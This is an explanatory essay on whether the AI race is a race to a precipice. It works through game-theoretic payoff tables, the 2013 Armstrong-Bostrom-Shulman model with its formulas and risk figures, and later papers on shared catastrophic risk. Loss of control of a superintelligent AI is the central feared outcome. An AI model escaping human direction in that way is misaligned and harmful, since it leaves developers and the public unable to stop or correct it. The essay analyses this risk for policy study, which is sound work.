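# Is the AI race a race over a precipice that no actor controls?

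## What is claimed when AI competition is called a race to a precipice?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to reach some level of AI capability first, or to stay ahead, because being ahead brings an advantage over rivals. The companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; the states are the United States and China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the word "race" for both companies and states. The precipice is a level of capability, or of haste, beyond which a catastrophe for all the competitors becomes likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used the image in the title of their 2013 mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice*. The idea behind the image is that each competitor might act sensibly, given what the others are doing, and the group might still end up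 in a catastrophe.

The catastrophe most often feared is loss of control, in which people, including the developer, can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Other feared catastrophes include war between great powers and new biological weapons.

Much of the claim's support now comes from inside the competing companies, where more than 1,200 employees signed a statement about it in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they share the view that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent uses the same reasoning to conclude that America must keep going: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

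### The argument in five premises

The claim is easier to check as an argument:

1. Precautions cost speed.
2. Being first is worth much more than being second.
3. Disaster, if it comes, falls on every competitor, whoever caused it.
4. One competitor's restraint does not remove the danger.
5. No binding agreement to hold back is available.

Therefore each competitor, choosing reasonably for itself, races, and together they bring about a catastrophe that all of them wanted to avoid.

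The safety-speed trade-off is the claim that precautions slow AI development. Testing a model before release takes time, and researchers who work on safety are not working on capability. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat safety as a tax on capability, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that ignoring safety is the faster and easier way to build a very capable system. Ignoring safety may not always be faster or easier, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can offset competitive pressure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, allow that a hurried developer might cause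 small accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose momentum.

The value of being first depends on who is racing. For a company, it may be customers and influence over standards. For a state, the strong version of the premise is that the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They think this advantage is the only plausible finish line for AI, but doubt that a narrow lead would secure it. If a laggard can copy or steal most of what the leader has, it loses less by coming second, which weakens the premise.

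Calling AI competition a race to a precipice assumes a shared hazard, meaning a disaster that falls on everyone. In ordinary business, by contrast, a reckless firm mostly ruins itself. Many AI failures are of this ordinary kind, such as a chatbot that embarrasses only its maker, so the premise concerns only the gravest outcomes, above all loss of control. Abraham and colleagues build the premise into their model by assuming that if either country develops a risky system, both suffer the same loss.

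This leads to the claim that restraint by one competitor does not remove the danger. A developer that stops while its rival continues gives up the prize but still faces much of the risk. Rendall and colleagues add a problem of judgement, the "unilateralist's curse": when several parties each decide for themselves whether something is safe enough to build, the least cautious one decides for all. But a competitor that slows down may relieve the pressure on the rest, so it doesn't follow that restraint makes no difference, although people often draw that conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

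The last premise is the most political. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it would be so easy and tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage to dispute it. The premise is much more plausible for states than for companies, because one government could bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no authority above Washington and Beijing could bind them.

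### Two payoff tables

We can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The game has two players, A and B, which may be companies or states. Each either races or pauses long enough to take precautions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything, including the chances of winning and of disaster. For most of what follows, only the order of the payoffs matters.

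A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may be dreadful for everyone. When there are several equilibria, the theory alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

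In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this, with A's number first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is A's dominant strategy. The table is symmetrical, so racing is B's dominant strategy too.

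That leaves one equilibrium. Joint restraint is not stable, because either player can move from 3 to 4 by breaking it. Nor is the case in which one races and the other pauses, because the pauser can move from 1 to 2 by joining in. Only when both race does a lone change of mind make a player worse off, from 2 to 1. And yet both would rather have the 3 they would get from pausing together. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces this definition of a social dilemma to the psychologist Robyn Dawes: each party does better by defecting whatever the rest do, and all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. (The name comes from a story about two suspects under separate interrogation, each with a reason to betray the other.)

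A's best choice in this game doesn't depend on what A believes about B. If A puts the chance that B will pause at *p*, and we take the numbers at face value, pausing is worth 1 + 2*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth one point more at every value of *p*, so even certainty that B will pause gives A no reason to pause. The lack of a binding agreement matters because A has a reason to pause only if something changes the payoffs. A 2-point penalty for racing, for example, would cut A's payoff for racing from 4 to 2 if B pauses and from 2 to 0 if B races, making pausing the better choice in both cases.

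The trust dilemma, which many writers call a stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one respect. The 3 and the 4 have changed places:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player that races alone still does far better than its rival, but it no longer does better than it would if both held back. One reason could be that even racing alone risks a disaster bad enough to outweigh the extra gain from winning.

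Now go through it again. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so A should pause. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing, so A should race. The best reply is to do whatever the other does, and there is no dominant strategy. Both pausing is an equilibrium, since a player that breaks away falls from 4 to 3. Both racing is an equilibrium too, since a player that stops alone falls from 2 to 1. (There is a third if the players may choose at random, but it does not matter here.)

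In this game, unlike the first, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. Two competitors who both want restraint can therefore end up racing only because each fears the other will. Giving them a way to check on each other might be enough to stop them, even without a penalty for racing.

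The five premises don't make a race unavoidable, because all five can be true in the trust dilemma, where joint restraint is stable once the players reach it. In that game, precautions are slow, the winner gets three times what the loser gets, the hazard is shared, stopping alone leaves a player exposed, and no court will enforce a deal. A race is unavoidable only if being first, after subtracting the risk of disaster, is worth more than both being second and joint safety. People who say "they'll build it if we don't" seldom argue that being first is worth more than joint safety.

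Specialists disagree about which table fits. Roussel and colleagues report that the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence assumes that racing is the dominant strategy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) say in *The Manhattan Trap* that the game is a trust dilemma when the prize is superintelligence. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the game can take either form, depending on how the shared risk compares with the reward for being first. Both tables also assume that racing is the right response to a rival who races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to endorse that assumption because, they argue, human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's victory.

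### Two ways for nobody to be in control

"No actor controls the outcome" can mean that no participant can stop the race alone, or that the winner does not control the AI it has built. People who worry about AI races tend to believe both claims and treat them as one, but either can be true without the other.

Two states could be in a prisoner's dilemma where neither can end the race by stopping alone, and the winner's superintelligence could do exactly what its owners want. The result could still be grim. Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever commanded such a system would hold a degree of domestic power probably incompatible with democratic checks, apart from what the system could do to other countries.

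Control could be lost even without a race. A single developer with no rivals, free to stop at any time and under no pressure to hurry, could still build a superintelligence that it mistakenly believed it could direct.

The two premises also interact, which is a problem for anyone who asserts both with confidence. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and draws people away from it. But the more likely loss of control becomes, the less valuable it is to be first, and a competitor that expected to lose control of its own AI would gain nothing by winning. Katzke and Futerman use this point against advocates of racing, arguing that an AI strong enough to overpower a rival superpower's military would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

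Competitors might race toward a machine that nobody can control because they think the odds of keeping control are good enough to justify the gamble, or because each thinks itself the careful one. In Time in May 2023, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". If every runner believes that, most of them are wrong, and bad judgement would contribute as much to the disaster as bad incentives.

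### A race is not always an arms race

In the strict sense, an arms race is a contest between states that build weapons against each other. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and all end up less secure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a toy version in which a state loses 1 by building nuclear weapons, but can take 2 from its rival if it gets them first. A lone builder ends up at +1 and its victim at −2. If both build, they get −1 each, and if neither does, they get 0, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire the weapons is a trust dilemma. Against an enemy that can hit back, striking first yields −2, which is worse than the 0 from neither side striking, but if the enemy is going to strike anyway, striking too yields −4 instead of −5. So even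 when the weapons are real, we can't tell from the term "arms race" which game the players are in.

Some of the competition over AI, notably the development of autonomous weapons, is an arms race in this sense, but a contest between two American companies for customers is not. Even when the competitors are states, a race to build superintelligence fits the old pattern badly. Rendall and colleagues write that earlier arms races also carried the dangers of being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, but that losing control to the technology itself is a new danger. Grace wrote in Time that some party could, at least in theory, get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

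Grace also argues, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that people going very fast does not show that going fast is in their interest. Grace imagines several cities, each hurrying to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The citizens are racing, but whether they should be depends on what is in the horse, and another city pulling harder is no evidence about that.

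## How does the original model of the race work?

In the two payoff tables, each player can only race or pause. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lets each competitor choose any level of precaution from none to full. The tables show only whether the players will race, but the report also gives formulas for the chance of disaster, which we can use to study how dangerous a race is and what makes it more dangerous.

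### Teams, scores and payoffs

There are *n* teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which stands for talent, money and whatever else makes it fast. Each team's capability is drawn at random, independently of the others', with every value from 0 to a maximum, *µ*, equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This is a simple trade-off between safety and speed, in which each increase in safety lowers the score by an equal amount.

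Once a team has won, the outcome depends only on that team's safety, *s*. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model before extending it, gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a team regards another's victory as 40% as bad as disaster.

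The quantity *µ* measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains exactly 1 point. If *µ* is 2, the strongest possible team is 2 points ahead of the weakest possible one, which is twice that gain. If *µ* is 0.1, ability can separate teams by at most 0.1 points, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how much safety each team gives up.

As a running example, two teams, A and B, compete with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, so they are bitter rivals, but ability matters a good deal. A's capability happens to be 1.5 and B's 1.1. The safety of the race depends on who knows those two numbers.

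### When nobody knows who is strong

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would achieve it.

Since all the teams are equally ignorant, suppose they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. To check whether this is a Nash equilibrium, we ask whether one team would gain by cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

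The cut changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The chance of that is ε/*µ* for any number of teams. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so turning a loss into a win is worth *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × *es*/*µ*.

The harm arises in the races that the team would have won anyway, a fraction 1/*n* of them. It still wins those, but the probability that its AI causes a disaster is higher by ε. The expected harm is therefore ε/*n*.

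At the equilibrium these balance:

*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so if *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

In the running example, *en* and *µ* are both 2, which puts A and B exactly at the threshold for full safety. If A lowered its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 50.5%, a gain of 0.005. But in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, it would now run a 1% risk of disaster, which cancels that gain. A therefore gains nothing by cutting safety, and the race is perfectly safe even though each competitor considers a catastrophe no worse than the other winning.

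With three more teams, the same cut still gains a team 0.005, but the team would have won only a fifth of the races anyway, so the loss from the added danger falls to 0.002 and the cut is worth making. The same is true for every other team. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety a little, then a little more in response to the others. The ratchet stops at *s* = 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 0.6, because winning is then worth too little for a slightly better chance of it to justify the extra danger.

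With five teams, the model produces the trap that the five premises describe. If all five chose full safety, each would have a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected payoff of 0.2. In equilibrium, each team's expected payoff is 0.08, and no team can raise its own payoff by being more careful alone.

### When each team knows its own strength

If each team instead learns only its own capability, a team that finds it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, because it would rarely have won anyway.

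In the two-team example, if every team started at full safety, only a team with a capability below 1 would want to cut safety. But once weak teams cut, a team slightly above 1 risks losing to one of them, so it cuts too. The next strongest team then faces the same risk, and so on all the way up the range of capability.

To see where it settles, consider a team with capability *x*. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all the teams follow the same rule, *s*(*x*), and stronger teams have higher scores. The team then wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Again they set the gain from a small cut equal to its cost, and after cancelling the common factors, the condition is:

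*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′)

Here *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It matters because if stronger teams are also much safer, the scores bunch together, and a small cut overtakes more rivals. The solution is a straight line:

*s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1)

Any team whose capability reaches *K* takes full precautions. For A and B, *K* is 2, so each team's safety is half its capability, or 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster, compared with no risk when neither team knew its own capability.

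Averaged over all possible draws of capabilities, the winner's capability is *nµ*/(*n* + 1), or 1.33 in the example, so its average safety is 0.667 and the risk of disaster is 0.333. In general, the risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* is below *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* is at least *K*.

### When everybody knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. Team A leads team B by 0.4, so Δ = 0.4.

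To overtake A, B would have to set its safety more than Δ below A's safety, *s*. B's AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, which is also B's expected payoff. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worth it only if *es* is greater than Δ, so A can set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving B a reason to overtake.

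With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, A's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. B loses, so its safety doesn't affect the outcome directly, but its recklessness keeps A's safety low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, calculate that B's safety is (1 − *e*) times A's. When *e* = 1, B takes no precautions, which brings its score level with A's, so A would lose if it were any more careful.

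Publicity can also make a race safer. If B's capability were 0.3 instead of 1.1, the gap would be 1.2, and A would know it could take full precautions and still win. With only private information, A would have kept its precautions at 0.75 in case its rival was stronger. But with two teams and *µ* = 2, the gap is less than 1 in three races out of four, and the danger in those close races outweighs the safety of the others, so the average risk with public information is 0.417.

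If *µ* is below *e*, the general formula is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). The average gap is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the term after the minus sign is what the winner's average safety would be if safety had no upper limit. When *µ* is *e* or more, some gaps are wider than full safety requires, and the formula needs an additional term, (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), to correct for the excess.

These are the risks of disaster with *µ* = 2 throughout:

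| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| *n* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| *n* = 5, *e* = 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| *n* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

### Why knowing more is dangerous

In every row of the table, the risk rises from left to right. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information and count it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. Ignorance keeps the risk lower in the model because every team might well win, so each has the same reason to care whether the winner's AI works. Once teams learn where they stand, the weak ones lose that reason, and a leader with a close rival could lose the race by acting on it.

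The order of the last two columns can reverse, though, when *µ* and enmity are both low. For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 0.556 with private information and 0.417 with public. Total ignorance is still the safest case there, with no risk. Raising *µ* lowers the private-information risk faster than the public-information risk. Private information is dangerous when the winner is weak, and since the strongest team wins, that requires every team to be weak, which soon becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. Public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close, which can happen at any level of strength and becomes rare only slowly. With two teams at *e* = 1, raising *µ* from 2 to 10 cuts the private-information risk from 0.333 to 0.013, but the public-information risk only from 0.417 to 0.097.

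Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate what happens when a competitor learns that the race is close. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After Sputnik, the government sped up its own project. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded the following month. The example fits the mechanism, but it is a weak test because they chose it as an illustration. They also find that the ranking of public and private information depends on how much luck affects the race.

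Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. Their model leaves out this drawback because it has no agreements in it. The result is therefore not a simple case for secrecy.

### Enmity, ability and the number of teams

Halving enmity in the two-team race cuts the risk by almost half, from 0.333 to 0.188 with private information and from 0.417 to 0.229 with public information. Teams mind losing less, so they give up less safety to avoid it. With private information, the capability at which a team takes full precautions falls from 2 to 1.5, so team A, at 1.5, becomes perfectly safe. With public information, a team needs a lead of only 0.5 to take full precautions, instead of 1. A leads by 0.4, so it now chooses a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster in that race drops from 60% to 20%.

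Enmity is also the quantity people can most plausibly change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues add to Armstrong's model a pledge by the winner to share its gains, which has the same effect as lowering *e*.

Even so, the private-information formula doesn't reach zero as enmity disappears. For two teams and *µ* = 2, it approaches 0.083. This is because a weak team that became more careful might lose to an even weaker, less careful one. Even a team that hardly minds losing therefore has some reason to stay ahead of the teams behind it.

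A higher *µ* always reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, because skimping on precautions gains less when ability decides the race. When *µ* is near 0, ability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines *µ*, so people can do little about it except steer research toward approaches that don't reward risk-taking.

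More teams usually mean more danger, for reasons that depend on what the teams know. When they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, an extra team lowers the expected harm to each team from making a small cut in safety, because each team wins less often and its cut can cause a disaster only if it wins. The extra team doesn't make the cut more likely to win the race. When capabilities are public, a bigger field puts the top two teams closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, and with five teams at *e* = 1 the leader cuts corners in 97% of races. With private information, two effects oppose each other. The best of five teams is stronger on average than the best of two (1.67 against 1.33), and stronger teams are more careful. But *K* rises from 2 to 5, so a team of any given strength is much less careful than before. In the table, the second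 effect is much larger.

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, the risk is 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks, and that a large field seldom has a low-capability winner. Their formula gives a slightly different picture. The winner cuts corners more often with five teams (24% of races) than with two (14%), but less severely. A winner that cuts corners has on average a one-in-three chance of causing disaster with two teams, and one in six with five.

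This exception is narrow. The risk is lowest with four teams, at 0.031, and with six it rises to 0.064, which is higher than where it started. If the capabilities are public, going from two teams to five at the same enmity and *µ* more than doubles the risk, from 0.120 to 0.265. The exception does not justify breaking up a laboratory, and Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations.

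### How often does the race end in disaster?

In the model, a race does not always lead to catastrophe. With no information, the risk is zero whenever *µ* is at least *en*. With private or public information, the risk is always above zero if teams have any enmity, but it can be very small. It comes close to 1 only if ability hardly matters or there are very many teams. With no information and *µ* = 2, fifty bitter rivals would have a 96% chance of disaster, while two would have none.

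Competition does not make teams completely reckless, because the prize is worth having only if it works. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has its own version of the model, Bostrom wrote that a race may push precautions to the minimum. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, argues that in many such models a race only leads to less safety than one would want, since a team would often prefer a smaller chance of a better prize.

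These figures show which way the risk moves when something changes, and roughly how the effects compare. They aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues didn't estimate *µ* or *e* from data, and it is hard to see how they could have. Even the findings about direction and relative size are conditional. According to the abstract of the 2016 journal version, the results point toward ways of making AI development safer if they persist in more realistic models.

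### What the model assumes

In the 2013 model, no team can decline to race. A team can choose full safety, but it is still in the race, and some team always builds the AI. Roussel and colleagues let states choose between racing and a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still win in their equations, so their moratorium is close to full safety in the 2013 model. Firms can actually stop in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each of two firms decides when to give up development for good and can see whether the other has done so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, firms can pause and resume whenever they like.

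Those two papers also drop the assumption that teams choose once. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level at the start and can't change it. It can't become more careful when its systems begin to alarm it, slow down because a rival has, or punish a rival for speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet by which teams might reach the equilibrium, but their equations don't include time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) introduces timing differently, by having players choose when to deploy. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the continuous range of safety levels with two strategies, safe and unsafe, and uses an evolutionary model to study which spreads. Its basic version also replaces the shared risk with one that falls only on the developer that behaves unsafely.

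The model also assumes that enmity runs from 0 to 1, so a rival's victory is never worse than disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster, but leave them out. At *e* = 1, disaster is also no worse than a rival's victory, which is a strange thing to believe about human extinction. This affects who would want an agreement. If A and B, with their public gap of 0.4, could bind themselves to full safety, A's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 but B's would stay at 0, so only A would gain from avoiding disaster.

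Roussel and colleagues say that they depart from the 2013 model by allowing disaster to be worse than victory is good. They set a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − *W* and disaster at −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* can be greater than 1. But only the relative distances between payoffs affect a choice. If we rescale their payoffs so that disaster is 0 and a safe win is 1, a safe loss is 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*). This is the 2013 model's payoff with enmity *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). If *W* is 1 and *C* is 3, enmity is 0.25. So the original model can already represent competitors who dread disaster far more than defeat by giving them low enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also puts no upper limit on how bad disaster can be.

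The model also counts only the winner's safety. Armstrong and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that if a careless team builds a disastrous AI before anyone else, that team has won. This defence works if there is a single dangerous moment and the race ends there, but not if systems are already dangerous during development or the losers carry on afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the assumption and lets a catastrophe start at any laboratory and destroy what all of them have at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it in an extension of their model, in which the loser's precautions can count for as much as half of the total. They also add luck, so that a higher score only improves the odds of winning, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. The 2013 model is the limiting case of theirs in which luck plays no part.

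In the 2013 model, any safety a team adds directly reduces its speed, and the team cannot change its capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so each firm partly chooses its own speed. The doubts about whether precautions really slow teams down apply here too. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, adds that an AI built to work closely with people may need to be safe to be any good. If he is right about a given precaution, teams will take it out of self-interest, and the model doesn't apply to it.

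Finally, every team knows exactly how dangerous its own project is. A team that chooses a safety of 0.4 knows that it is accepting a 60% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest uncertainty about safety levels as a refinement but don't pursue it, so all the danger in their model comes from incentives rather than misjudgement. Their teams never make the kind of mistake that Grace's overconfident runner makes on the thin ice.

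## Does a larger shared danger make competitors hold back?

Two recent papers disagree about whether competitors hold back more when a shared disaster would be worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan first wrote in December 2025, concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when competitors deploy a dangerous AI. Roussel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, conclude that states would stop out of self-interest if the disaster would be bad enough. Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a competitor adds by racing when its rival is already racing.

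### The risk that one more racer adds

Take a competitor whose rival is racing. If the competitor races too, the probability of disaster is *p*₂. If it pauses, the probability is *p*₁. Let *a* be what racing is worth to it on average if there is no disaster, *b* what pausing is worth if there is none, and *L* its loss in a disaster. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*₂)*a* − *p*₂*L*, and pausing is worth (1 − *p*₁)*b* − *p*₁*L*. So racing is the better reply when

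(1 − *p*₂)*a* − (1 − *p*₁)*b* > (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L*

The left side is the gain in expected winnings from racing. On the right, the loss is weighted only by *p*₂ − *p*₁, the risk that the competitor's own racing adds.

Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −*L*. If both competitors race, each has an even chance of winning (*a* = 0.5), and the risk of disaster is 0.20. A competitor that pauses while its rival races has a one-in-ten chance of winning (*b* = 0.1). If the rival racing alone would create a risk of 0.18, joining the race adds 0.318 to the competitor's expected winnings and 0.02 to the risk, so the competitor will pause only if *L* is more than about 16. If the rival alone would create a risk of 0.10, the competitor pauses when *L* exceeds 3.1. If the rival alone would create the full risk of 0.20, the competitor never pauses, however large *L* is.

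The total risk matters much less. If the risk is 0.60 when only the rival races and 0.61 when both do, the race is three times as dangerous as before, but the competitor still pauses only if *L* is at least about 16. The total has some effect, because a disaster also destroys the winnings and so shrinks the left side of the inequality. But when *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal, this effect can only reduce the advantage of racing, not turn it into a disadvantage.

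The same calculation works for a competitor whose rival is pausing. Assume that there is no danger if both pause, and that a lone racer wins nine times in ten:

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | With a pausing rival, pause if *L* exceeds | With a racing rival, pause if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 | never |

When one racer is enough to create nearly all the danger, competitors have a strong reason not to be the first to race but hardly any reason to stop alone. In the middle row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the loss is 1 and a trust dilemma when it is 5. The larger shared danger makes joint restraint stable, but a competitor that expects its rival to race will still race.

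The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues belongs in the bottom row because a single accelerating country imposes the whole shared cost, *c*. Joint restraint is stable in their model when *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for arriving first and second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country beats a hurried one. Racing is still the best reply to racing, however large *c* is. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country raised the risk further.

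*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar assumption, that the first superintelligence to arrive determines the outcome for both sides. If neither side builds, neither gains or loses anything. A lone builder wins *W* if its AI is safe and loses *D* if it isn't, so joint restraint is stable once the probability of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. But unless disaster is certain, neither side gains by pausing while the other builds. In the post's comments, its author adds that if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does.

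### How the loss drops out

Tan starts from real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment like a financial option. The investor can invest now or wait and learn more, and the worse a mistake would be, the more waiting is worth. A rival makes waiting less attractive, because whoever waits may lose the prize.

Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The value of a working AGI, *V*, moves up and down at random. The probability that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The payoffs are:

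Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both. A state prefers leading to following when the first line is greater than the second, and in that comparison the expected loss cancels. What remains is a threshold for *V* that does not depend on *D*:

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

A state with no rival would compare leading with doing nothing, which is worth 0. Its threshold would be (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which does rise with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though each expects a loss.

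For example, let π be 0.8, *I* 10, *D* 200 and *S* 0. The two thresholds are then 12.5 and 62.5. If *V* is 50, leading is worth −10 and following is worth −40, so a state would rather lead. If *D* doubles to 400, leading is worth −50 and following −80, so leading is still better by 30. The lower threshold stays at 12.5 but the upper one rises to 112.5, which widens the suicide region.

Tan infers that even a serious accident, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. But the probability of disaster still matters somewhat, because only the disaster's size cancels out of the threshold for deploying, while π remains. If an accident convinced both states that π was 0.4 instead of 0.8, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25, which wouldn't be enough to stop them in the example.

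As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. The model predicts this, but governments that did not believe the warnings would also have sped up.

### What the cancellation depends on

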